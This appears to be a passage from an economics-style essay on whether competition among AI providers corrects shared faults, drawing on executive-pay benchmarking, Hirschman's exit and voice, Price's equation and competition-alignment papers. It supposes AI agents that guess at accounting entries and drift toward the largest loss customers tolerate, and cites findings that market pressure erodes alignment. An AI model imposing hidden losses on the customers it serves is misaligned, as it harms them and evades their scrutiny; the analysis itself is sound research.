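Large companies usually set their chief executive's pay by looking at a *peer group*, a list of about a dozen companies they regard as similar. They say this is how they find the market rate. If a few companies on the lists overpay, the market rate rises, and even careful companies that pay no more than the market rate end up paying more.

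DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky (2010), in *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay*, estimated how much this could matter. In their data on American listed companies, median total pay for chief executives rose from $1.6 million in 1993 to $3.2 million in 2005, after inflation. Companies seldom disclosed their peer groups in those years, so the researchers constructed likely ones from industry, size and performance. They simulated boards paying each executive according to his or her actual rank in the group, and adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the historical rise. Then they reran it with the pay of *leapfrogs*, executives who had jumped from below the 70th percentile of their group to above the 80th in one year, held to the 75th percentile.

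The mildest version of the cap exempted newly appointed executives and those whose company's performance could justify a jump, and it affected only about 5% of executives in a typical year. Yet removing the leapfrogs eliminated up to half of the growth in average pay. An outsized rise affects other executives' pay as long as it remains in the comparisons, and its effect spreads as companies grow or shrink and join different comparison groups.

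Repeated jumps are essential to this mechanism because generous targets alone do not push pay up indefinitely. DiPrete and colleagues point out that if every company aimed for the 55th percentile of a fixed group, low pay would rise to that point and then stop, apart from the usual annual adjustment.

The simulation assumes that boards follow their peers, so it cannot show that they do. Its result also depends on how the researchers drew up the peer groups. When they compared each executive with those at somewhat larger companies, the effect shrank, and for median salary and bonus it almost vanished. DiPrete and colleagues argue that this is because a flattering peer group hides a leapfrog by making a large pay rise look average. They may well be right, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

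They also discuss a more dramatic result from a 2008 model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, in which companies bid against each other for talent. If 10% of companies decide to pay double, pay doubles at every company. DiPrete and colleagues object that the same formula produced implausibly high pay when they raised the share towards 50%. The model also relies on strong assumptions about how talent is distributed and how much more it is worth in a large company. It illustrates how a minority could move a whole market, but its exact multiplier deserves little weight.

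Executive pay has also gone down. In *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, Kaplan calculated that average pay for the chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500 fell by more than 46% between 2000 and 2010, with share options valued when granted. He also found that the pay of top lawyers and investors had grown at least as fast as that of chief executives since the early 1990s, although no captive board approves it. He concluded that the market for talent explains a meaningful part of executive pay.

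This is good evidence against a ratchet that can only raise pay, but the median fell only slightly over the same decade. Kaplan infers from the narrowing gap that boards had become much less likely to award unusually large packages. If so, such awards largely stopped, while the typical executive kept most of the earlier increase. That pattern is compatible with the account by DiPrete and colleagues, though market forces could also explain it.

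Boone and Paz provide more direct evidence in *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market* (2023, revised April 2026). They used the peer groups that about 1,000 companies a year disclosed between 2006 and 2023. Pay at similar companies moves together for many reasons, so they looked for variation unrelated to the company under study. They used the part of its peers' pay that came from those peers choosing unexpectedly well-paid companies for their own comparisons. A 10% rise in peers' pay from this source was associated with a rise of 5.1% to 8.8% at the company. The link was stronger for peers the company had named than for similar companies it had left out.

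The effect also appeared at companies with strong governance and no sign of having picked peers to justify higher pay. Boone and Paz add that greed need not be the original motive. A board might choose highly paid peers to reward an executive who has done well, and thereby raise pay at companies it has never dealt with.

Their estimates roughly suggest that such feedback amplifies an initial rise by a limited amount and does not run away. Suppose that something raises pay everywhere by 1%, and that each company then raises pay by 0.51% for every 1% rise among its peers. The successive rounds add 0.51, then 0.26, then 0.13 percentage points, and the total rise settles at about 2%. If companies follow by 0.88%, it settles at about 8%. It would never settle only if companies matched their peers' rises in full. The calculation treats all companies as alike and assumes that the response persists.

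The test does not clearly classify a company that pays its chief executive the market rate. Its pay changes when its alternatives change, because a replacement would cost the market rate, so this is not drift. Yet nobody there need be taking as much as possible, and any extraction may have happened years earlier at a different company. Pay can therefore respond to alternatives without anyone at the company intending to extract more. The pay studies also examine only one kind of alternative, what rival companies pay. They don't show whether a company would pay less if it found a capable deputy willing to do the job for half the money, which would be the equivalent of a better non-AI option.

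### Training towards what customers accept

An AI system could become responsive to its customers' outside options in a similar way. Suppose a provider updates its accounting agent every month by testing several versions, discarding those that make too many customers cancel, and keeping whichever of the rest is cheapest to run. The cheaper versions look up fewer bank records and so guess more often. Customers' losses rise until they begin to cancel, and when they cancel depends on their alternatives. This happens even though nobody at the company has decided to exploit customers and no version of the agent contains information about those alternatives.

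On any single day, this agent looks like a drifting one. It treats the firm that kept its bookkeeper exactly like the firm that didn't, because both use the same version. The difference shows over a year of updates. Suppose the work is worth 100 and the typical customer could get 40 without AI, so the loss has climbed to 60. If bookkeepers become easier to hire and the non-AI option rises to 70, customers start cancelling once the loss exceeds 30, and the monthly selection brings it back down to about 30. A system that had drifted to 60 would stay there and lose its customers. The test therefore has to run long enough to include retraining.

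Customers' acceptance alone does not raise the loss. In this example the preference for cheap versions raises it, and in another, ratings that reward flattery might. If the provider only discarded the versions customers rejected, and chose among the rest for unrelated reasons, the loss could stay anywhere below the limit. Changing the customers' alternative would then have no effect until the limit fell to the current loss, much as a weak outside option has no effect on a bargain.

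When several providers train in this way, they can reproduce Diamond's result without anyone reasoning about prices. In the earlier example, providers A, B and C have losses of 10, 12 and 15, and the switching cost is 5. Suppose they update in turn. A's selection process raises its loss to 17, because customers stay until the loss is 5 more than B's. B's best rival is now C, so B can go to 20. C can then go to 22, and A's next update takes it to 25. C reaches 60 on its sixth update, and A and B reach it on their seventh. At 60, customers would do as well without AI.

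The climb depends on each provider caring only about keeping its current customers. A provider that could win new customers with a visibly better service would have a reason to select for quality instead. The climb also depends on each system fully matching its rivals' losses and then adding 5. Companies only partly follow their peers when setting executive pay, and systems that followed each other to the same degree would stop well short of 60.

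## Why switching providers does not correct a shared decline

When a service gets worse by accident, losing customers can prompt the provider to find the fault and fix it. The economist Albert Hirschman described this process, and a case in which it fails, in the second chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). In his account, a firm's quality slips for some incidental reason, not because anyone is trying to exploit customers, and its managers could restore it if they turned their attention to the problem.

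### Hirschman's uniform decline

In Hirschman's model, a drop in quality drives some customers away, and the lost revenue prompts managers to look for the cause. The managers may not notice if only a few customers leave, and the firm may fail before it can recover if nearly all of them do. Hirschman therefore thought that a firm needs both alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inattentive ones, whose money keeps the firm going while it fixes the problem.

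Hirschman imagined the same drop in quality at every firm in an industry at once. Suppose three accounting agents, each with 1,000 customers, all begin guessing at unmatched payments, and 100 customers leave each provider. If they split equally between the other two, every provider loses 100 customers and gains 100. Revenue doesn't change, so it doesn't warn managers that quality has fallen. Hirschman suggested that merging the firms might then help their customers. With nowhere else to go, they would complain instead of moving from one deteriorating firm to another, and the remaining firm might act on the complaints.

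Each provider in this example has one clue to the decline, since it closes 100 accounts and subscription companies usually watch cancellations closely. But it also gains 100 new customers who complain about a competitor, so a manager could easily attribute the turnover to ordinary competition.

Hirschman considered an exactly simultaneous and uniform decline highly unlikely. In his more realistic version, a new product has faults and harmful side effects that appear only in use. Customers try one brand after another, all equally faulty, and take a long time to put any pressure on the manufacturers. Competition helps the manufacturers here, because customers look for a better brand instead of complaining about the one they have. The brands need not get worse together in this version, because they share the fault from the start.

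AI agents fit this version fairly well. The forty-person firm finds some of its wrong entries only at year end, so a one-month trial of a rival would not reveal errors of that kind. If the firm tried each of the four providers for a full year, it would need four years to learn that they all make the same errors, and by then the providers would probably have replaced the systems it tried first.

The parallel is weaker for repairs. Hirschman's managers can restore quality once they know it has slipped. If a provider's agent guesses because of how every provider trains such agents, the provider might get the warning and still not know how to fix the problem.

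### How much switching can correct

Competing providers always differ, and any difference gives customers a reason to switch. A short formula gives how large the difference must be for switching to offset a shared decline.

The average loss across customers, which gives more weight to providers with more customers, can be tracked from one generation of AI systems to the next. The common drift per generation, m, is the amount by which every new system's loss exceeds its predecessor's. The variance, v, is the average squared difference between a customer's loss and the average loss, and reflects how much providers differ. The strength of switching, β, measures how readily customers move towards lower losses. If β is 0.1, a provider's share of customers grows by a tenth when its loss is 1 below the average and shrinks by a tenth when its loss is 1 above.

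Write s for a provider's share of customers, L for its loss and M for the average loss. After customers have moved, the provider's share is s × (1 − β(L − M)). Multiplying each new share by that provider's loss and adding up the results gives M − βv. The next generation then adds m to the loss at every provider, so

change in average loss = m − βv.

With m = 2 and β = 0.1, if two equally large providers have losses 10 apart, the variance is 25 and the average loss falls by 0.5 per generation. At a variance of 20, the average stays constant. If the two providers' losses are only 4 apart, the variance is 4 and the average loss rises by 1.6 per generation, compared with 2 if nobody switched.

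The same formula gives the average loss of the new systems themselves if every developer starts from the customer-weighted average of the last generation. That assumption would roughly hold if developers copied popular systems more than unpopular ones.

Price (1970) derived the general form of this result in *Selection and Covariance* for changes in gene frequency, and noted that it also applies outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes during it, those who pass have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled. Switching can likewise lower the average customer's loss without improving any AI system. A longer version of Price's equation has a second term for changes within individuals, which in the AI case is m.

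Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, apply Price's equation to firms. They call variance the "fuel" of selection because it shrinks as customers move to better firms. The table shows how quickly it shrinks for two providers that start with equal market shares and losses of 15 and 25, when m is 2 and β is 0.1.

| Generation | Loss at the better provider | Its share of customers | Variance | Average loss | Average loss if nobody switched |
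|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 50% | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 17 | 75% | 18.8 | 19.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 19 | 94% | 5.9 | 19.6 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 99.6% | 0.4 | 21.0 | 26 |
| 4 | 23 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 23.0 | 28 |

In the first generation, switching more than offsets the drift. By the third, almost everyone has moved to the better provider, and the average loss is again rising by nearly 2 per generation. Switching gives a one-time reduction of 5 in the average customer's loss, and it cannot reduce the loss further because the better provider is drifting too.

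A lasting correction therefore requires a steady supply of new differences. Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006) write in *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change* that "uniform populations are devoid of evolutionary potential". For the variance in the example to stay at 20, providers would have to keep trying things their rivals don't, and some of these experiments would have to turn out well. Copying makes this harder because, if every developer starts from the same average, the old differences disappear in a single generation and new experiments have to supply the whole variance each time.

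Switching also lowers the average loss no faster when that average is high. Providers with losses of 115 and 125 have the same variance as providers with losses of 15 and 25, so customers move between them at the same rate. If drift outpaces switching when the average loss is low, a higher average does not by itself reverse this in the formula, at least until customers reach the absolute limit and give up AI.

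### What the formula leaves out

Several assumptions behind these figures make switching look more effective than it is. One is that customers notice every loss in full. If they notice only half of each loss, they respond half as strongly, β falls to 0.05, and the variance needed to hold the average steady doubles from 20 to 40. Another is that customers respond to even a tiny gap between providers. With a switching cost of 5, nobody would move between two providers whose losses are 4 apart, and the average loss would rise by the full 2.

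Other assumptions make switching look weaker than it might be. The formula adds the same amount of loss to every provider. If losses grew by the same percentage, the gaps between providers would widen. For example, if losses of 15 and 25 doubled to 30 and 50, the variance would rise from 25 to 100, and switching would have a much stronger effect. The formula also leaves out newcomers. Andersen and Holm add separate terms for firms that enter and leave a market. A newcomer with a loss well below everyone else's would attract customers and restore some variance.

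Competition might also reduce m itself. Andersen and Holm report that in studies of productivity, the movement of business towards better firms often accounts for a fairly small share of the total improvement, and most of it happens inside firms. They suspect that some of this internal improvement is a response to competitive pressure. If they are right, the formula understates the effect of competition. A provider that fixes a shared fault before its rivals will win customers, so it has a reason to try even when the decline is uniform. But Hirschman argues that it cannot learn from its revenue that anything needs fixing.

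Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, worked out how selection changes a population of competing firms, relating the change in features such as the average to features such as the variance. But the force of selection has proved difficult to measure in real markets, and estimates differ widely. Metcalfe and Ramlogan describe research by John Baldwin and Wulong Gu on 35,000 Canadian manufacturing plants. Baldwin and Gu attributed 48% of productivity growth in the 1980s, and 40% in the 1990s, to output moving between existing plants. When they applied a different accounting method to the same data, improvement inside the plants accounted for about 70% of the growth, up from less than a third. Selection between firms is evidently real, but a β taken from this research would be little better than a guess, and v would have to be measured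 separately among AI providers.

### What prices show about shared changes

Nobody has measured how customers respond to a shared decline in AI services, but economists have measured something similar in shop prices. A rise in one shop's costs is like a decline at one AI provider, because customers can go elsewhere, while a rise in every shop's costs is like a shared decline.

In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, went to court to stop the office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot from merging. The companies said the merger would lower their costs, and that they had historically passed on two thirds of such savings to customers. In *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998) tested the claim about passing on savings, using evidence Orley Ashenfelter had presented for the FTC. They matched 30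 products that both chains sold and examined monthly prices and costs at about 500 Staples stores in 1995 and 1996.

When the researchers looked only at Staples' own costs, a 10% fall in cost went with a 5.7% fall in price, not far from what the companies claimed. But most changes in Staples' costs also affected Office Depot. Once the researchers accounted for Office Depot's costs, a 10% fall in Staples' costs alone lowered its prices by only about 1.5%, while a 10% fall at both chains lowered them by about 8.5%. The court relied on the 1.5% figure, since savings from a merger would go to the merged company alone, and temporarily blocked the merger.

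The same estimates apply to increases, because Ashenfelter and colleagues found no significant difference between rises and falls in cost. If the cost of pens rises 10% for Staples alone, Staples raises its price by about 1.5% and absorbs most of the extra cost, since it would lose customers to shops that had not raised their prices. If the cost rises for everyone, the other shops raise their prices too, and Staples can follow. Under perfect competition, a firm could not pass on any of an increase that it alone faced. Most of the earlier studies that Ashenfelter and colleagues cite on excise taxes, which raise costs for a whole industry, found that sellers passed on slightly more than the full amount.

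The merging companies reasonably objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens, which made up only 2.3% of Staples' sales, and that 27 were items whose prices shoppers watch closely. Ashenfelter and colleagues replied that a second set of products, which the companies' own expert had matched for another purpose, gave nearly identical results. Any errors in Staples' cost records would make the 15% estimate too low, because they would have no effect on prices but would look like cost changes that Office Depot did not share.

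Competition may not explain the whole gap between 15% and 85% either. If it did, Staples should have passed on less of its own cost changes where it faced more rivals. FTC staff found that the share passed on varied little with the number of competing superstores or with which chains they belonged to. That share also depends on how demand changes as prices rise, so it does not measure competition directly.

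The comparison with AI has a more basic limit, which is that Staples chooses its prices and can absorb a cost increase by accepting less profit. A provider whose agent has started to guess at payments can't absorb the errors in the same way, though it could cut its price to make up for them. Competition would force it to do so if it were the only one getting worse, but would put little pressure on it if all its rivals were getting worse too. Shoppers can also see the price of a pen in advance, while customers can't see the loss from guessed entries in advance. The Staples figures show that competition can restrain changes at one seller much more than changes at all of them, but they don't provide a percentage that one could apply to AI.

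### Whether complaints can do the work instead

Hirschman called the alternative to leaving *voice*, meaning an attempt to change an unsatisfactory situation instead of escaping from it. For a customer, this usually means complaining. When a decline is shared, complaining has an advantage over leaving because it does not require a better alternative. A passenger whose flight leaves two hours late can see the delay from the timetable, without knowing whether other airlines are also late. A customer who complains can also explain what is wrong, which the company often cannot learn from a cancelled subscription.

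Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied complaints of this kind using several million tweets to or about the seven major American airlines, posted between August 2012 and July 2014. They matched the tweets to passengers' home cities and to official delay records. On days when an airline's punctuality in a city got worse, people there tweeted more to or about it, and the increase was greatest for negative tweets and those mentioning delays. The effect was also stronger where the airline dominated the local airport. Airlines replied publicly to more than 20% of the tweets, and were more likely to reply to customers who came from cities they dominated or who mentioned the frequent-flyer programme.

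To explain the pattern, Gans and colleagues model complaining as an informal bargain. The customer reports a problem, the company offers some compensation, and the customer leaves if it does not. If complaining takes time and trouble worth 1 to the customer, and the company expects to earn 20 in future profit from that customer, a promise of 3 in compensation is worth keeping. If competition has reduced the expected profit to 0.5, the company will pay at most 0.5 to keep the customer, so complaining is not worth the trouble.

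Telephone customers, too, seem to complain less when they have more choice. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, studied complaints about local telephone service in the United States. They found that competition could in theory make complaints either more or less common, but their data largely supported Hirschman's conjecture that customers switch instead of complaining as an industry becomes more competitive. Gans and colleagues point out that these complaints went to the federal regulator, not to the companies.

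Neither study measured whether complaints restored the lost quality, and an airline can reply to a complaint on Twitter without making its flights more punctual. But if AI customers behave like telephone customers, they will tend to respond to poor service by switching providers and make less use of complaints. Switching does little to correct a shared decline, and complaints might do more.

The selection formula gives a rough idea of when Hirschman's merger would benefit customers. A single provider has no rivals to differ from, so v is zero and switching corrects nothing. In the example where v is 4, the merger would give up a correction of only 0.4 per generation, so customers would gain if complaints reduced the provider's drift by more than that. Where v is 25, complaints would have to reduce it by more than 2.5. This calculation ignores the higher prices a monopolist could charge. It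 also assumes that the monopolist would listen, which Hirschman doubted, since customers who cannot leave have little to threaten it with.

When there are several providers, a customer can credibly threaten to leave even when all of them are equally bad. By switching, the customer loses only the switching cost, while the current provider loses all its future profit from that customer. A hospital group with a large contract could probably use this threat to get an engineer's attention.

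Smaller customers are more likely to get a refund than a repair. Suppose guessed entries cost each of a provider's 1,000 customers 20, but only 50 of them notice and complain. Refunding those 50 costs the provider 1,000. If correcting the system would cost 5,000, the provider saves money by paying the refunds instead, and the other 950 customers go on losing 20 each. Complaints can also fade as people get used to poor service. Gans and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Silke Forbes showing that airline complaints depend on what passengers expected, and a firm that has only used agents that guess may not expect anything better.

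## What a choice of providers is worth when their faults are correlated

A customer who can pick the best of several AI providers usually does better than one who has to take whichever comes along. How much better depends on the number of providers and on how much their losses differ. If the losses mostly rise and fall together, having many providers to choose from adds little.

### The best of several similar providers

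Suppose nobody knows how large the agency loss at each provider will be until its next system comes out. Each loss is normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two providers' losses is ρ. At ρ = 0, knowing one provider's loss doesn't help to predict another's, and at ρ = 1 all the losses are identical.

Each loss is then the average, plus a shared part with standard deviation σ√ρ, plus the provider's own part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Choosing a different provider doesn't change the shared part, so the customer can only look for a provider whose own part is low. The best of n providers is expected to beat the average by

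σ√(1 − ρ) × m,

where m is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, derived the general rule for getting such results at any ρ from those at ρ = 0. The value of m is 0.564 for two draws, 1.163 for five and 2.249 for fifty. It is half the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws, for which Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a formula. With σ = 10, the gains are:

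| Providers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 5.0 |

Fifty providers whose faults have a correlation of 0.95 are worth slightly less to the customer than two unrelated ones. At that correlation, it would take several million providers to match five unrelated ones.

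Adding a single provider built differently would help far more. If five providers have a correlation of 0.95, adding a sixth that is unrelated to them raises the expected gain from 2.6 to about 7. But competition may not produce such providers. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Raghavan that competition between generative AI models tends to make their content more alike, although stronger competition can counteract this.

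Correlation also makes it harder to find the best provider. Suppose a month's trial measures each provider's loss with a random error of standard deviation 5, and the customer picks whichever of five providers did best. At ρ = 0, the trial error reduces the expected gain only from 11.6 to 10.4. At ρ = 0.95, it reduces the gain from 2.6 to 1.1, because the error is larger than the real differences between providers. With a switching cost of 5, as in the earlier examples, most such trials would not be worth acting on.

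A low correlation does not protect against a decline that is certain to happen at every provider, because adding the same amount to every provider's loss changes neither σ nor ρ.

### Competition between providers with different faults

The table treats losses as luck. Providers that choose how their systems behave can also respond to each other, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* makes the best case that this protects customers. Collina and colleagues give each party a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every action the user might take in every possible situation. Write u for the user's function and U₁ to Uₙ for the providers'. The paper's condition requires weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

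|w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action in every situation. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' utilities is their *convex hull*, so the condition is that the user's utility, apart from a constant, lies within ε of the hull. No single provider has to be anywhere near the user.

An example from the paper has a judge advised by two lawyers. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 when the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when the judge convicts an innocent one, and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 when an innocent defendant goes free, 1 when a guilty one does, and nothing for a conviction. The lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly. (The weights add up to 2 here, which doesn't affect the result.)

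Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and only the lawyers know which. If the judge heard only from the defence lawyer, the lawyer would do best by describing every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant described as innocent would then be equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits when in doubt, would acquit them all. The judge would average 5/3, no better than by convicting everyone without listening.

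Now suppose both lawyers commit to a policy in advance, and the judge listens only to the one whose policy is more useful. Under the defence lawyer's policy, the prosecutor averages 2/3. If the prosecutor promised to tell the truth about every defendant, the judge would average 2 and would choose the prosecutor, whose average would double to 4/3. The defence lawyer's policy therefore cannot last. A prosecutor's policy of calling everyone guilty cannot last either, because the defence lawyer would get nothing from it and 2/3 from telling the truth. Whenever the judge averages less than 2, the lawyers' averages also add up to less than 2, and at least one of them would gain by being honest.

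The proof for AI providers follows the same steps. Each provider commits to a policy, as it does in practice when it releases a trained model, and the user tests them all and signs up with the best. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no provider could gain by changing only its own. Suppose a perfectly aligned provider would give the user 0.90 and ε is 0.03.

1. If the user is getting less than 0.90, any provider could adopt the perfectly aligned policy and win the user. The outcome would be the same whichever provider did so.
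2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this, so each of them likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The same is then true of the weighted average of their utilities.
3. That weighted average, plus c, is within 0.03 of the user's utility. Under the aligned policy it is at least 0.87, so at present it must be at least 0.87 as well.
4. The user is therefore getting at least 0.84.

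In general, the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned provider. The condition only has to hold for outcomes that could occur in an equilibrium or under the aligned policy.

This result depends on competition. Collina and colleagues also consider a case where the judge hears both lawyers, but each lawyer ignores the other and uses the policy that would be best if no other lawyer were present. The prosecutor then calls everyone guilty, which gives the judge no information, and the judge is back at 5/3 even though the lawyers' interests still add up to the judge's.

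### How well mixtures of models match people

The first tests of the condition used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement problems. GPT-4.1 mini played the user and was instructed to rate each action from 0 to 100 as an ordinary person with common sense would. Collina and colleagues then had another model reword those instructions 100 times, and treated GPT-4.1 mini under each new wording as a separate, imperfectly aligned provider. The best weighted average of the 100 providers' ratings had about 52% less squared error than the ratings of the best single provider.

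A repeat of the test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with each film's average human rating as the user's utility. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. When the weights could add up to any total, the reduction was about 75%, and the mixture used only about 26 of the 100 versions.

These percentages are weak evidence about rival companies, because all 100 "providers" were one model under different instructions. The film test suggests that these versions shared errors, since a plain average of all 100 matched human ratings less well than the best single version did. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have removed nearly all of them. The weighted mixtures did better because they could favour versions whose errors offset each other.

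A third test, on the survey dataset OpinionQA, is closer to a real market. It compared nine language models with people who had answered American opinion polls, using 50 random respondents from each survey panel. The best mixture of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models were added. The dataset dates from 2023, so the models are old. All three tests measured average error, but ε is the worst error over every action and situation, which could be much larger.

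Collina and colleagues also simulated competition among up to six providers and calculated the worst equilibrium for the user. The user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level. It was usually higher, but in some cases exactly equal, so the guarantee cannot be improved in general. Going from one provider to two usually brought a significant gain. In the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, they report that competition reliably helped when the condition held, but did not always help when it failed.

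### Adding the same fault to every provider

A shared drift can make the condition fail. Let d be a function that adds the same amount to every provider's utility for a given action in a given situation. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average changes by exactly d too:

w₁(U₁ + d) + … + wₙ(Uₙ + d) = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + d.

If d is the same for every action and situation, the constant c absorbs it and the guarantee is unchanged. A provider whose utility changes by the same amount whatever the user does has no reason to behave differently. If d varies, c can absorb only the midpoint of its range, so ε can grow by as much as half that range, unless a different set of weights cancels some of the drift.

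In the paper's motivating example, two medical models each favour their own sponsor's drug. Suppose that the average of the two equals the doctor's utility on a scale of 0 to 100, and that both models then add 10 points to the value of prescribing any drug, needed or not. Every weighted average of the two now overvalues at least one of the drugs by 10 points or more, compared with prescribing nothing. The best choice of c splits that error into 5 points on either side, so ε is 5, and the guarantee falls from perfectly aligned service to 10 points below it.

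A third model with the opposite fault would restore the guarantee. Suppose an insurer's model started with a 30-point bias against all drugs, which the shared drift reduces to 20. With equal weights on the three models, the biases of 10, 10 and −20 cancel, and the condition again holds exactly. Adjusting the weights can keep the biases cancelled until the drift reaches 30. Beyond that, all three models are biased towards prescribing, and no weighted average of them is neutral. A single model with no bias would also be enough, since it could be given all the weight.

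Shared drift more directly undermines the paper's second explanation of how the condition might come about. Suppose every developer aims at the user's utility and misses at random, independently of the others, so that each provider's expected utility equals the user's. With enough providers, the plain average of their utilities is then close to the user's, even if each provider's own utility is far from it. By the paper's formula, 415 providers are enough for ten actions, ten situations and an error of at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. A real market might need fewer, but it has far fewer than 415.

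If training pushes every developer in the same direction, the expected utility is u + d rather than u, and adding providers brings the average closer to that wrong target. If errors are partly correlated, adding providers cannot remove all of the error either. When individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, the average of five has a standard deviation of 4.5. With a correlation of 0.8, that figure is 9.2, and it never falls below 8.9 however many providers are averaged.

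A weaker guarantee does not necessarily leave the user worse off. Setting aside the sponsors' brands, suppose a drug greatly helps 80% of patients and is 5 points worse than nothing for the other 20%. With their 10-point bias, both medical models favor prescribing it to everyone. If both recommend this, neither gains by switching to honest advice, so the situation can persist. But the doctor loses only 1 point per patient on average, although the guarantee allows a loss of up to 10.

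If both models already gave honest advice, the doctor would lose nothing, because a model that started to overprescribe would lose the doctor's business. An honest equilibrium can therefore survive a shared drift in what providers want. The equilibrium the market reaches depends on where it starts. In the paper's simulations, each provider starts with the policy it would choose as a monopolist. In the doctor's case, both would start by prescribing to everyone, and neither would have a reason to change.

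All of this applies to providers that want something from the user and respond to competition. The providers of the accounting agents that guess at unmatched payments may be different. They might want exactly what the customer wants, so that ε is zero, and still not know how to train an agent that reliably asks instead of guessing. The first step of the proof would then fail, because no provider could adopt the perfectly aligned policy.

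The theorem also assumes an unusually capable user, who can work out exactly how useful each provider would be. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly stylised. When customers are less discerning, competition might even make providers' systems worse. El (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models competing for audiences and found that market pressure to optimise can systematically erode alignment.

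### One model for everybody, or one for each user

Real providers serve many customers who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues compare providers that can tailor their policy to each user (as with a chatbot that remembers its users) with providers that must offer everyone the same one (as with a model that anyone can download).

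The personalised version needs a condition much like the original. Each provider's utility must be a sum of parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information common to the providers. Some providers can violate the condition, as long as a suitable group satisfies it.

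A single policy for all users can fail even when the same condition holds exactly. Suppose two users each want to know a fact that only the two providers know, and will do nothing unless they learn it. The first provider gains 1 if user A acts on the fact and 2 if user B does nothing. The second gains 1 if B acts on it and 2 if A does nothing. If both providers stay silent, each gets 2. If either revealed the fact, it would inform both users and get only 1, so both providers stay silent and neither user learns the fact.

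With personalised policies, the first provider can inform A but not B, for a total of 3. The second provider has the same reason to inform B. Both users end up informed, and each provider gets 1, less than if both providers had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete until prices fall to cost.

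Personalisation also protects existing users when new ones arrive. In another of the paper's examples, a provider gives its only user full information, and the user's payoff is 1. A second user then arrives, whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. If the provider must treat both alike, it stops informing either, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. If it can set separate policies, the first user's guarantee still holds.

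For providers that must offer everyone the same policy, the paper proves a guarantee under a stricter condition: each provider's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities. In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, errors were 30% to 40% larger for this condition than for the personalised one. The guarantee also weakens when there is a group to which no provider gives much weight. With one provider, the factor that multiplies the error ranged from about 7 for the best model to more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced this factor by orders of magnitude, because different models suited different groups.

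This is good evidence that a few varied providers can serve a varied public much better than one. But personalisation deals with conflicts between users, not with a fault shared by all the providers. If every provider's utility gains the same bias for a given user, every weighted combination with a positive total weight gains it too. The benchmark can also decline. If every accounting agent stopped looking up bank records, the information common to all the providers would shrink, and a perfectly aligned provider limited to that information would do worse. The forty-person firm would get worse books even though the guarantee still held.

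## Why rival AI providers might drift in the same direction

Competing AI systems can share a fault for several reasons, but only some of these would make the fault worse over time. If every provider's system learned a bad habit from the same body of old text, customers would have equally poor choices from the start, but the habit would not add to later drift. Tolerated loss keeps rising only if something pushes all the providers in the same direction with each new generation of systems.

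### Text that every provider uses

Developers first train language models to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, so a mistake common in that text is likely to turn up in every developer's model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that events had already settled. The models' errors were strongly correlated, and on average all three overestimated the chance of a "yes".

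People made similar mistakes before they had ChatGPT to consult. On technology questions settled before its launch in November 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models. Across five subjects, human errors followed a similar pattern to the models' errors, which suggests that the models learned old human biases. The evidence is thin, with only 16 of those early technology questions. On health questions, the models overestimated by 12 points while people did not. Spiro also mentions similar training on human feedback and similar model designs as possible reasons for the shared errors, but does not test which of them matters.

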